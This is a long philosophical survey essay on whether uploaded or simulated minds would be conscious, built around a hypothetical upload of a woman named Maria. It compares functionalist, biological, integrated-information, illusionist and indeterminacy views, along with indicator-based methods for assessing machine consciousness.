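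On this account, people learned to use "conscious" from examples of experiences and from ideas such as being open to introspection. Nearly everyone assumed that experiences were not physical, so nobody needed to decide whether being non-physical was part of the word's meaning. People who become physicalists do have to decide, and they can say either that consciousness is physical or that it doesn't exist. Brown and Papineau think neither statement is a mistake about the world. There may still be practical reasons to prefer one. For example, if the witch-hunters of Salem had come to believe that the women on trial had no magic powers, it would have been perverse to keep calling them witches.

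The account extends to Maria's case. Organisation and living tissue have always gone together, so people have had no need to decide which one the word "conscious" requires. A working upload would force them to choose. The account also explains why there can be a fact about whether Maria was conscious even if there is none about her upload. Brown and Papineau point out that an indeterminate word can still definitely apply to something that would qualify however people made the word precise. Before the operation, Maria had both the organisation and the tissue, so she was definitely conscious. Her upload qualifies on only some ways of making the word precise.

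Brown and Papineau give the example of a cat, which might count as conscious on every reading of the word. They add that it might be unclear for other reasons whether "conscious" applies to cats. Papineau had earlier been more sceptical. According to *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of his 2002 book, he held in the book that not even an omniscient God could decide whether a cat is conscious.

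Pain differs from stars and caloric because many people think that a full description of a computer running Maria's upload would leave out whether the upload felt pain. Once astronomers knew where the stars were and what they did, nobody thought that a further fact about them was missing. Brown and Papineau accept that some real questions here don't depend on the word "conscious", such as whether a scientist who has only ever seen black and white learns something new about the world when she first sees red. Anyone who thinks she does will not accept that the dispute about the upload is merely verbal.

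### Anthis's argument and the existence of mountains

Anthis goes further and concludes that consciousness, as people usually talk about it, does not exist. He calls his view consciousness semanticism. His argument has six steps:

1. Consider the usual definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like to be" an entity, and the usual way of using the word, as in "Is this entity conscious?"
2. The definitions are all imprecise.
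3. The usage implies precision, because people ask the question as if it had a correct answer.
4. So the definitions and the usage are inconsistent.
5. A property exists only if someone with all relevant knowledge and power could precisely sort all entities by whether, and to what extent, they have it.
6. So consciousness does not exist.

To support the second step, Anthis imagines that engineers have built a sophisticated AI and understand every detail of how it works. He asks what they should check for to find out whether it is conscious, and the definition "something it is like" doesn't specify this. A realist can accept this and still think that the definition picks out a definite property without providing a test for it, and that an omniscient being would know whether the AI had experiences. The example shows that we have no procedure for answering the question, but Anthis needs to show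 that the question has no answer.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, which has strange results when applied to ordinary properties. Even someone who knew everything about hair could not sort every man into bald or not bald. Mount Davidson in San Francisco is only 282 metres high, and no survey could settle whether it is a mountain or a hill. If a property exists only when it draws a precise line through all such cases, there is no such property as being bald or being a mountain. Anthis accepts this kind of result. In his sense, brightness doesn't exist either, though it does in the everyday sense, as a rough cluster. But Everest is still a mountain, and borderline cases like Mount Davidson don't make anyone doubt it. If consciousness fails to exist only in the sense that mountains fail to exist, Maria could still be clearly conscious and a stone clearly not.

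Anthis first states a weaker form of his definition, which requires only that we could sort the *vast majority* of entities. By that standard, mountains do exist, because almost everything in the universe, from electrons to teacups, is clearly not a mountain. Consciousness may well exist too, if electrons and teacups clearly lack it. Anthis says that his argument works with either version, but it works with the weaker one only if "conscious" is so poorly defined that it doesn't even exclude teacups. He seems to believe this, since he says that an omniscient being could not classify anything other than itself. But this is a much stronger claim than that the word is vague, and hard cases such as computer programs don't support it.

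Someone who rejects the definition of existence can keep the first four steps. Anthis suggests that such a reader take the argument to be about whether consciousness is "potentially discoverable", or vaguer than we make it out to be. If the first four steps are right, people who ask whether Maria's upload is conscious expect the word to be more precise than its definitions are. They should instead ask what mental capacities the upload has, which scientists can investigate, and decide which capacities to call consciousness. Biologists already treat viruses this way, studying how they reproduce inside living cells without trying to discover whether they are really alive. Anthis himself would look for capacities such as learning from rewards, pursuing goals and having states like moods. An accurate upload of Maria would presumably have all of these.

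He also thinks it makes no sense to say a program has a 10 per cent chance of being conscious unless the speaker has first defined "conscious" precisely. It would be like giving odds on whether a virus is alive.

Anthis describes one discovery that would make his view matter less. Suppose scientists found a brain circuit that they could switch off, and people then reported that everything was the same except that it no longer felt like anything to be them. Suppose also that AI systems reported experiences if and only if engineers gave them this circuit. Anthis thinks that calling beings with the circuit "conscious" would still be a decision, but an easy one. He considers such a discovery extremely unlikely. Even if it happened, someone like Seth could ask whether an electronic copy of the circuit did everything that mattered, or only produced the reports.

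### A rock used as a table

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares asking "Is this digital mind really conscious?" to asking whether a rock is a table. Suppose you eat a picnic lunch off a large flat rock on a beach. The rock holds your food as a table would, but it has no legs and nobody made it for that purpose. Whether it is a table clearly depends on how we choose to use the word, and studying the rock would not help. Tomasik thinks the same is true of whether a digital mind is conscious.

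A friend objected to Tomasik that he knew what pain was by pointing inward at his own. Tomasik answers that pointing would be enough to define an electron, because all electrons are physically identical. Minds all differ, so pointing at your own leaves open how similar another one has to be. This is a fair point about minds as wholes, but they might still share one underlying property, as samples of gold do. Tomasik's comparison with tables assumes that conscious minds have no such property in common, and the friend would deny that.

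Tomasik calls himself an eliminativist, though he doesn't deny that people are conscious. In a second essay, *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), he proposes replacing the concept with more exact descriptions of what minds do, as biologists replaced "élan vital". He calls consciousness a fiction only in the sense that nations and tables are, because people draw their boundaries. He would describe how insects respond to injury and what their nervous systems do with the signals, rather than ask whether insects feel pain. In his view, these facts are part of what we mean by pain, not just evidence for it.

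Tomasik wants to reduce suffering, so he needs to know which minds to worry about. In the first essay, he solves this by defining a conscious emotion as a physical operation that he cares about morally. This reverses the usual order, in which Maria would care about her upload's cries because she thought it was in pain. On Tomasik's definition, the upload has conscious pain because someone cares about what is going on in it. Two people could then know everything about the upload, disagree about whether it was conscious, and both be right by their own standards. Tomasik replies that even if there were a special "pain particle", we would still have to choose to care about it. That is true, but whether the upload contained any of the particles would still be a matter of fact.

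### Whether experience can be half present

If "conscious" is like "table" or "bald", there should be borderline cases of consciousness. Many philosophers think there can't be, because even a headache so faint that you hardly notice it is still an experience. We may be unsure whether fish are conscious, just as we may be unsure whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but we expect scientists to settle only the question about fish.

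Michael Antony defended this view in two papers. In *Are Our Concepts CONSCIOUS STATE and CONSCIOUS CREATURE Vague?* (2008), he gave conditions we must meet to conceive of a borderline case of anything, and argued that we can't meet all of them for conscious states. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), he had already argued that if consciousness has no borderline cases, it can't be identical with any complex physical or functional property, because those properties do have borderline cases. For example, a brain can lose its cells one by one, and a pattern of activity can break down little by little. The argument therefore threatens Seth's theory as much as the functionalists'.

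In *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), Jonathan Simon starts from the claim that a competent speaker, given the right description of a borderline case, can always see what makes it borderline. If you know how many hairs a man has and where they are, you can see why he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not. But however full a description you have of an animal's brain, you can conceive of a zombie with exactly that brain and no experience at all, so the description doesn't show you that the animal is a borderline case. No other description would do better, and Simon concludes that there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

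Physicalists have a good reply to this. Simon's principle may be true of "bald" but false of "conscious". "Bald" is obviously a word about hair, so a description of someone's hair can show us that the word only half applies. Papineau holds that our concepts of experiences have no such built-in connection with descriptions of brains. If he is right, then even if a brain were a borderline case of consciousness, a description of it would not show us that.

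In a 2013 paper, Philip Goff considered the view that experience is a nonphysical property that arises by law when matter is organised in the right way. If vagueness belongs only to words and not to the world, these laws must specify an exact point at which experience begins, perhaps down to a single particle, and any such point seems arbitrary. Goff argued that people who hold both views should accept panpsychism, on which experience was there all along.

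Evolution raises the same difficulty. Brains developed gradually from simpler nervous systems, so there seems to be no generation in which experience could have suddenly begun. Michael Tye thought in 1996 that consciousness was vague, but he later changed his mind. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), he tried to reconcile a sharp boundary with gradual evolution. He proposed that a basic ingredient, which he calls consciousness*, has no borderline cases and is already present in the smallest particles, so it never had to evolve. The organisation of brains did evolve gradually, and it turned this ingredient into experiences of pain, colour and so on. This proposal keeps both the sharp boundary and gradual evolution, but it adds something to physics that no physicist has needed.

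In *Borderline Consciousness* (2023), Schwitzgebel argues that there are borderline cases of consciousness because every alternative is less plausible. There are four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line somewhere between people and things such as stones, or some beings are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. He argues that anyone who takes an ordinary scientific view of consciousness should reject the first three. A sharp line, for example, would have to fall between two almost identical animals, or between two almost identical moments in one animal's development.

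Schwitzgebel also explains why borderline experience seems inconceivable. When we try to conceive of it, we try to imagine what it would be like. If we succeed, we have imagined a definite experience, which is a clear case of consciousness. If we fail, we conclude that borderline cases are impossible. But nobody could pass this test, because it requires a definite experience of not definitely having an experience. Schwitzgebel is right that we learn nothing from failing it. This removes the main objection to borderline cases, but the evidence that they exist has to come from the gradual way brains evolve and develop. That evidence is weaker if gradual changes in a brain can have abrupt effects.

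### From a vague word to an unsettled fact

Maria would learn little about her upload from borderline cases of this kind. A snail might be borderline because it has only a little of what humans have a lot of. Maria's upload has all of her brain's organisation, if the technicians copied it correctly, but no living tissue. Someone can therefore accept that snails are borderline cases and still think that the upload is definitely conscious, or that it definitely isn't. The half-replaced brain in Mogensen's reply to Chalmers is a better candidate for a borderline case, because only part of it is living.

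A word can also be vague without anything in the world being unsettled. "Warm" is vague, and there may be no answer to whether a room at 19 degrees is warm, but the room still has an exact temperature. If "conscious" is like "warm", Maria can stop using the word and ask about whatever corresponds to the temperature. For her, that is what, if anything, the upload will feel when its hand touches the stove.

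Papineau agrees that nothing about the doppelganger itself is indefinite. It "definitely feels as it does, however that is", and the only open question is whether this is enough like human pain for us to call it pain. That is a reasonable answer about pain, since the upload's experience might be like a burn in some ways and unlike it in others, just as people sometimes hesitate to call a strong itch a pain. But the answer doesn't work for consciousness in general, because something that definitely feels some way is definitely conscious. On consciousness, Papineau speaks instead of the doppelganger's "mode of being", and he says that slugs, plants and stones have modes of being too. Maria will say that she is not worried about having a stone's mode of being. To answer her, he has to deny that there is any sharp difference between feeling something and merely existing in some condition.

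Physicalists have some reason to deny that the question of whether an upload is conscious has an answer. If the facts about the upload are all physical and functional, then someone who knew them all would know everything about its condition, and whether to call it conscious could be only a question about how to use a word. Chalmers holds that experience is a property beyond the physical and functional ones, so the upload would either have that property or lack it, however loosely people use the word. Physicalism alone doesn't establish Papineau's conclusion that the question has no answer. A physicalist as strict as Papineau could think that "conscious" already refers to one particular physical or functional property, and so hold that the question has an answer.

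Even people who accept his view would have to decide how to treat the upload. Brown and Papineau make a similar point about free will. They think it is indeterminate whether a choice that obeys the laws of physics can count as free, but they also think that whether to blame people for such choices is a real moral question that can be asked without using the words "free will". Similarly, people could stop arguing about whether the upload was conscious and still disagree about whether anyone should hurry to move its hand off the stove.

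## Where the positions part on uploaded and simulated minds

Whether Maria's upload would feel the stove may depend on how her technicians build it. Suppose they have every measurement they need and can offer her three versions, each with the same kind of artificial body:

- The molecular upload tracks every molecule in her brain, including the chemicals that drift between cells.
- The neuron-level upload keeps only her neurons, their connections and the rules for when each one fires.
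- The optimised upload starts as a copy of the neuron-level one, but its software looks for savings. It watches how a group of simulated neurons responds to incoming signals, finds a shorter calculation that gives the same results, and runs that instead.

If all three always send the same signals to the body, each pulls its hand off the stove and says in Maria's words that it hurts.

Customers might well end up with something like the optimised upload. Campero and colleagues point out that translating a program for a different kind of machine can change the order of its steps, add some and remove others. A company that ran uploads would save money by going further, and it might not mention this to customers, since the uploads would behave the same. The main positions judge the three versions as follows:

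| Position | Molecular upload | Neuron-level upload | Optimised upload | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are enough (Pelczar) | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious | All three respond as Maria's brain would |
| The organisation of neurons is enough (Chalmers) | Conscious | Conscious | Not guaranteed | The faster code lacks part of that organisation |
| The organisation of molecules is needed | Conscious | Probably not | Probably not | Only the molecular upload has all of it |
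| Living material is needed (Seth) | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious | No computer continually rebuilds itself |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious as a whole | Not conscious as a whole | Not conscious as a whole | Only the hardware's causal structure counts |
| Computation needs an observer (Lerchner) | Not because of its program | Not because of its program | Not because of its program | A program is only a description of the machine |
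| Illusionism (Frankish) | Probably under the same illusion as Maria | Probably under the same illusion | Only if it can still introspect | Neither Maria nor an upload has phenomenal consciousness |
| "Conscious" is indeterminate (Papineau) | No fact | No fact | No fact | Past use of the word doesn't settle such cases |

No position in the table favours either of the other uploads over the molecular one, so Maria should choose that one if she could have any of the three, but it would need vastly more computing power. The choice between the other two is harder. Almost everyone will allow some optimisation, since skipping multiplication by 1 surely damages no one's mind. But the software could replace larger and larger groups of neurons until only something like Block's machine, with its stored replies, remained. A functionalist who thinks that machine is mindless has to say that optimisation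 starts to endanger the mind at some point, and nobody has a principled way of telling where.

Chalmers's replacement argument seems to allow a great deal of optimisation. Suppose an optimiser replaces only an upload's simulated visual areas with code that sends the same signals to the rest of the upload. The upload still makes the same judgements about what it sees. If it is absurd that an attentive person could lose her colour experience without noticing, the new code must preserve that experience, even if it is a long table of stored answers. The same reasoning applies to hearing and touch. The argument fails only when the optimiser replaces the processes that notice and judge, because there may then be nobody left to be mistaken. Someone who relies on the argument therefore has reason to accept stored answers in place of vision. If she refuses, she has to admit that a person, including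 Joe, could fail to notice a large loss of experience.

### What evidence could decide between them

Chandaria and colleagues make the disagreement about grain precise by calling a level of description critical if it is the coarsest one that keeps every difference relevant to consciousness. Let *g*(*s*) be the neuron-level description of a detailed physical state *s*. If the neuron level is fine enough, any two states *s* and *s*′ with *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s*′) come with the same experience. If the molecular upload felt pain and the neuron-level one didn't, the neuron level would be too coarse. If the optimised upload felt exactly what the neuron-level one felt, a coarser level might be enough.

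Some findings suggest that mental states should not be identified with the firing of particular neurons. Campero and colleagues describe work from Earl Miller's laboratory showing that the neurons that maintain a memory vary from one trial to the next. Miller has argued that the memory is stable in the brain's electric fields. It could instead be stable as a pattern across many neurons, which a neuron-level simulation would include. The exact timing of firing also seems to matter in some cases, such as smell, so a simulation that kept only the average firing rate might lose something.

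In the discussion of *No software/hardware separation in the brain*, a commenter who reports a 23-year career in computational neuroscience defends the neuron level, arguing that neurons carry enough information, and change fast enough, to account for the detail of conscious experience and how fast it changes. In the commenter's view, a rough simulation would not reproduce one person's experience exactly, but it would produce "something very much like an average human experience". This argument shows that neurons could encode what we experience, but not that encoding it is enough for having the experience, which Seth and Tononi deny.

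Experiments on people can show how much detail a simulation needs to behave like Maria, but not whether experience depends on further detail. People report experiences by moving muscles, which requires neurons to fire. If a chemical or a field affects what people report, it must change which neurons fire or when, and better rules for the simulated neurons might capture that effect. If it changes experience without ever changing how neurons fire, nobody will ever report the change.

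Experiments are also of limited use in deciding whether a computation is independent of observers. Lerchner could accept every result of the tests that Ma and Kanai propose and still deny that the organisation they reveal amounts to experience. The main thing functionalists lack is a rule for which physical systems run a program, one that includes ordinary computers, excludes rocks and isn't invented for the purpose. Even such a rule would show only that running a program is an objective matter, not that it is enough for experience.

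A similar problem arises about what the upload's states represent. Rosa Cao argues that a state is a representation only if something downstream uses it for some purpose. In an upload, that user may be inside the system, because the part that moves the upload's hand uses the signal from its fingertips. If the user had to be a person reading a screen, the meaning of the upload's states would depend on us.

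Scans of brains and computers can't show directly whether consciousness is a definite fact beyond the physical and functional ones, because both sides can accept the results of every scan. The main evidence for a further fact is the strong impression that a complete physical description would leave something out. Solving the meta-problem of consciousness would explain where this impression comes from. That might give us less reason to trust the impression, but it wouldn't show that the impression is false.

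Chandaria and colleagues try to set this disagreement aside. They assume only that lawlike connections exist between how a system is organised and what it experiences, and that researchers can discover them. Physicalists, panpsychists and many dualists can accept this assumption and investigate together which grain matters. Papineau is harder to include. He can agree that researchers will learn which brain properties accompany human experience, but he thinks nothing determines which of those properties a machine must have to be in pain. On his view, we would have to choose the right grain for machines, so it makes no sense to be 80 per cent confident that a particular grain is correct.

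### Why the upload's own reports don't help

Asking the uploads would be pointless because all three would give the same answers. In terms of probability, evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis like this:

odds after the report = odds before it × *P*(report if it feels pain) ÷ *P*(report if it feels nothing)

The technicians designed each upload to say what Maria would say. If an upload burns its hand, it will say that it hurts whether or not it feels anything. The probability of that report is 1 in either case, so someone who was 30 per cent confident that the upload could feel pain should still be 30 per cent confident after hearing it.

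An upload's reports do show whether the copying worked. If it said that the world had gone silent, the technicians would know they had made a mistake with its hearing. A chatbot's claim to be conscious shows less about its inner workings. Chandaria and colleagues note that engineers train such systems to reproduce what people say, so the systems will say it whether or not they have the states that normally lead people to say it. An accurate upload says that it is in pain because it has copies of the processes that led Maria to say so. This is a reason to take its report more seriously than a chatbot's, but only for those who already think the copied processes might be enough for experience.

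Someone can consistently trust people's reports of consciousness and doubt an upload's. McLean explains in *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* that someone who rejects functionalism knows that she is conscious and made of living tissue, and assumes that other living people are conscious too. She has no similar basis for assuming that a computer is conscious. Consciousness also doesn't require reports, since patients with complete locked-in syndrome can be conscious without being able to move at all.

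A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum adds, in response to Mogensen's paper, that our reality might be a simulation and that we wouldn't necessarily be able to tell what it ran on. If we were in a simulation, our own experiences would prove that simulated people can be conscious. But a biological naturalist can reason in the opposite direction and conclude from her headache that she is not in a simulation. Neither she nor the commenter can find out by introspection what produces a headache.

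### McLean's argument from fuzziness

McLean used to accept computational functionalism, and one of his main reasons for doubting it combines two of these disagreements. He compares computation to a feature of a map and consciousness to a feature of the territory:

1. Which program a physical system runs is fuzzy, because it depends on how someone describes the system.
2. Whether a system is having an experience, and what the experience is like, is a definite fact that does not depend on any description.
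3. If having an experience were the same thing as running a program, the one would be exactly as definite as the other.
4. So having an experience is not the same thing as running a program.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise could mean several things. If it means that a system runs a program only when somebody says so, Chalmers's account of implementation gives a functionalist grounds to reject it. If it means that one system can run several programs at once, it is probably true but doesn't make anything indefinite. The gate with three voltage levels definitely computes AND on one reading and OR on the other. A functionalist may have to accept the strange result that one computer has more than one experience at a time, but each of those experiences could still be definite.

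The premise is most plausible if it means that running a program has borderline cases. Suppose some of the computer's chips make mistakes, at first once a year and eventually every second. At some stage there will be no answer to whether the machine is still running Maria's program. If consciousness can't have borderline cases, then it can't be the same thing as running that program. But, as with Antony's argument about borderline cases, the same reasoning would also rule out consciousness being a biological process. McLean is a materialist, so he would need to find a physical property with no borderline cases. Campero and colleagues mention one type of candidate, the topological properties of electromagnetic fields. A topological property, such as being in one piece, might be all or nothing, although nobody has shown that experience depends on one.

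People who think that "conscious" is a loose term reject the second premise. Papineau thinks there may be no fact about whether a silicon double is in pain, and Anthis thinks that even someone who knew everything could not say which programs are conscious. On their view, computation and consciousness may both be fuzzy, so the argument gives them no reason to distinguish the two. McLean lists the second premise among his assumptions and doesn't argue for it in the essay. His argument shows that if running a program is fuzzy, computational functionalists can't also hold that consciousness is always definite. Someone who is more confident in functionalism than in that claim can keep functionalism and give up the claim.

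McLean also argues against a demanding version of functionalism, in which the program determines every aspect of the experience. He says his objections have much less force against the claim that a simulation would have similar experiences, or some experience. That weaker claim would matter a great deal to Maria, who might sign even if coffee tasted slightly different to her upload.

### Questions that could replace the original one

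The question of whether uploaded minds have experiences may be unanswerable as it stands. Anthis would split it into a scientific question about an entity's mental capacities and a decision about which capacities to call consciousness. Scientists have made some progress on questions about mental capacities, finding evidence, for example, that honeybees have states resembling moods. Anthis describes the decision as relatively arbitrary and compares it to the history of the word "star", which once applied to any small bright object in the sky. People later discovered what these objects were made of, but they still had to choose which ones to call stars, and they narrowed the word to masses of plasma held together by gravity.

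The scientific question is especially useful for the optimised upload. Engineers could check whether the upload still has anything like a mood that builds up over a morning and affects many later decisions, or only code that produces the remarks a person in that mood would make. Maria might care about the difference whatever she thinks about consciousness.

Critch's interviews suggest another substitute, which he calls "intrinsically valued cognition", meaning mental activity that people value for its own sake. Maria would list the activities she values in this way instead of asking whether an upload is conscious. If she cares most about introspection and the sense that her life has a purpose, the technicians could look for the processes behind those in each upload. Two people with different lists could reasonably want different things from an upload.

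The obvious objection is that these questions leave out what people care about. Maria values enjoyment because of how it feels, not as a pattern of processing that might go on without being felt. Someone who wants to protect a simulated person from a cruel owner also wants to know whether the cruelty hurts, and it seems she can't learn that from a list of capacities. McLean worries about a future full of simulations that everyone takes for conscious people but that have no experiences and, in his view, no moral value.

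Anthis replies that the moral importance of a belief is not evidence that it is true. He is right, and the objection would fail if it claimed that consciousness must be a definite property because morality requires it. But the objection can also be that, even if people can't answer the original question, answering a different one may not tell them what they wanted to know.

Tomasik's view provides a more direct reply, which is that when Maria burns her hand, we care about the processes themselves, and a full description of them leaves nothing out. This reply works if there is no further fact about experience, but if there is one, the substitute questions leave it out. Someone who is unsure whether there is such a fact can't use the substitute questions to avoid the original one, though she will still need answers to them.

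Chandaria and colleagues report that, according to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a system suffers only if it is conscious, has a model of itself that makes its states feel like its own, can be in negative states, and can't recognise those states as mere representations. Scientists could look for the mechanisms behind the last three conditions in Maria's upload. An accurate copy would presumably have all of them, but whether it was conscious would still be in dispute.

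Chandaria and colleagues warn that protecting systems that feel nothing could take resources from people and animals that do feel, while ignoring systems that can suffer could create a class of "digital slaves". Running many copies of one upload would make a mistake more serious, because each copy might be a separate person who could suffer.

### What philosophers think

David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about some of these questions in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. On consciousness, about 33 per cent accepted or leaned towards functionalism, 22 per cent dualism, 13 per cent the identity theory, 8 per cent panpsychism and 5 per cent eliminativism. About 39 per cent thought some future AI systems would be conscious, and 3 per cent thought some existing ones were.

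When the survey asked what happens to someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation, about 54 per cent favoured "death" and 27 per cent "survival". A philosopher who thinks the emulation would be a conscious copy can also answer "death", so these figures don't show that most philosophers expect uploads to have no experiences. The teletransporter case also raises the question of whether a copy is the same person, but there about 40 per cent chose death and 35 per cent survival. Since philosophers were more pessimistic about the digital emulation, some of them probably doubted that a digital system could have a mind like the original.

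### How researchers assess particular systems

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues have developed a way to assess AI systems for consciousness without relying on the systems' own statements. They derive indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, which are features that a conscious system should have if a theory is right. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so an AI system with such a broadcasting mechanism has one indicator. In their 2023 report, they listed 14 indicators and judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, though they found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the indicators.

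The method would give Maria's neuron-level upload a very high score, because the theories describe human brains and the upload copies one. The score would not answer her question, because Butlin and his colleagues assume computational functionalism. The method would be more informative about the optimised upload. If the faster code had replaced the broadcasting mechanism with something that merely produced the same outputs, engineers could find this out by inspecting the code. They would then have to decide how closely a mechanism must resemble the human one to count. Chandaria and colleagues call this the Specificity Problem, a term from a 2021 paper by Henry Shevlin, and expect it to arise for every indicator.

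Their own model drops the assumption of functionalism. It considers a system at five levels: its behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, the functions that keep an organism going, and its interaction with its environment. For each level, the indicators give a probability that the system has the organisation that matters there. The overall result is

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + *w*₄*p*₄ + *w*₅*p*₅

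where *p*₁ to *p*₅ are these probabilities and each weight *w* is someone's confidence that consciousness depends on that level. A human being scores 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00 under any weights. A fly also scores highly, because the evidence about it is strong at the levels of the organism and its environment.

Suppose someone is certain that Maria's upload has the right behaviour and computations but lacks the organisation at the other three levels. If they give each of the five levels a weight of 0.2, the result is 0.4. If they instead give computations a weight of 0.8 and the other levels 0.05 each, the result is 0.85, even though they have learned nothing new about the upload. The model shows where their confidence comes from, but for a system this well understood, nearly all of it comes from the weights.

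### Sorting the objections

In November 2025, Campero and colleagues classified 14 objections to consciousness in digital systems by the level they concern and by how much they would rule out:

| Level | Computational functionalism is wrong or incomplete, but digital consciousness remains possible | Digital consciousness faces serious obstacles | Digital consciousness is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
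| Inputs and outputs | None | The computation would take too long | Minds do something no program can; minds depend on chaotic interaction with the world |
| Algorithm | The machine's architecture matters; physical time matters | Representations need a user | Processing must be analog |
| Physical make-up | Unused responses can't matter; self-producing life matters; quantum properties matter | Brains are too complex and interconnected | Integrated information theory; slicing a computer in two; electromagnetic fields |

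Only six of the 14 objections would make a conscious digital upload impossible if they succeeded. Campero and colleagues disagree among themselves about how good the objections are, and they acknowledge that some could belong in a different category depending on how they are interpreted.

One of the six comes from John Lucas and Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency. Lucas and Penrose argue that people can often see that such a system is consistent, so human thought must go beyond anything a program can do. But people make mistakes about consistency, and being able to see that a simple system is consistent doesn't show that anyone could do so for a system as complicated as their own brain. If Lucas and Penrose's conclusion were true, no digital upload could match Maria's behaviour, so the three uploads could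 not exist as described.

The objection about analog processing would also rule out all three uploads, and Campero and colleagues note that it counts against mind uploading as well as AI. Mathematicians have shown that some equations have solutions that no digital computer can calculate. Nobody has shown that brains solve such equations, or that consciousness would depend on their doing so.

The slicing problem, which goes back to Nick Bostrom, concerns how many experiences an upload has. In the thought experiment, technicians gradually slide a sheet of insulation through every wire and component of the computer that runs Maria, splitting it into two thinner computers that do exactly the same thing. Since both now run her program, a computational functionalist should apparently say that there are two streams of experience. But the current in each half flows just as it did before, and it is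 hard to say when the second stream began, or why it needed the insulation. A functionalist could answer that the halves become separate systems once neither can affect the other, which would happen gradually. The number of experiences would then be indefinite in between, but McLean's second premise doesn't allow that answer.

Pausing an upload strengthens the objection about physical time that the slow calculation with pen and paper raised. If the company paused Maria's upload in the middle of a burn and restarted it a thousand years later, the upload would remember a single continuous pain. Derek Shiller, one of Campero's colleagues, asks whether the experience would continue through the gap or whether the upload would feel nothing during it. A functionalist can say that nothing is felt while nothing is being computed, but she would have to explain why the much shorter gaps between an ordinary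 computer's steps don't also break up experience. If timing matters, functionalists can add it to their account of computation, so Campero and colleagues don't count this as a reason to think digital minds are impossible.

The Co-Sentience Initiative's website, Computational Functionalism Debate, is a larger collection, with 42 arguments on both sides at its launch. Besides the arguments from octopus pain and from replacing neurons, it includes one from the success of AI: computers have mastered one human ability after another, so consciousness should be no different. McLean objects that this assumes consciousness is an ability, which is what functionalists need to show. An argument from physics on the other side is that what happens next in the physical world depends only on its present state, so consciousness can't depend on a series of past steps. A functionalist could reply that consciousness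 depends on what the system's present state is disposed to do, but Maudlin's argument about idle parts would then apply.

The site warns readers not to judge a position's strength by the number of arguments for it. It also has a quiz that checks whether people's intuitions conflict. According to the initiative's early research, most people have some conflicting intuitions, even if they otherwise lean firmly one way. For example, someone might agree that Dave would stay conscious as surgeons replaced his neurons with chips, but refuse to believe that a clerk calculating with pen and paper could produce a headache. To hold both views consistently, that person would have to identify something the chips do that the clerk doesn't.
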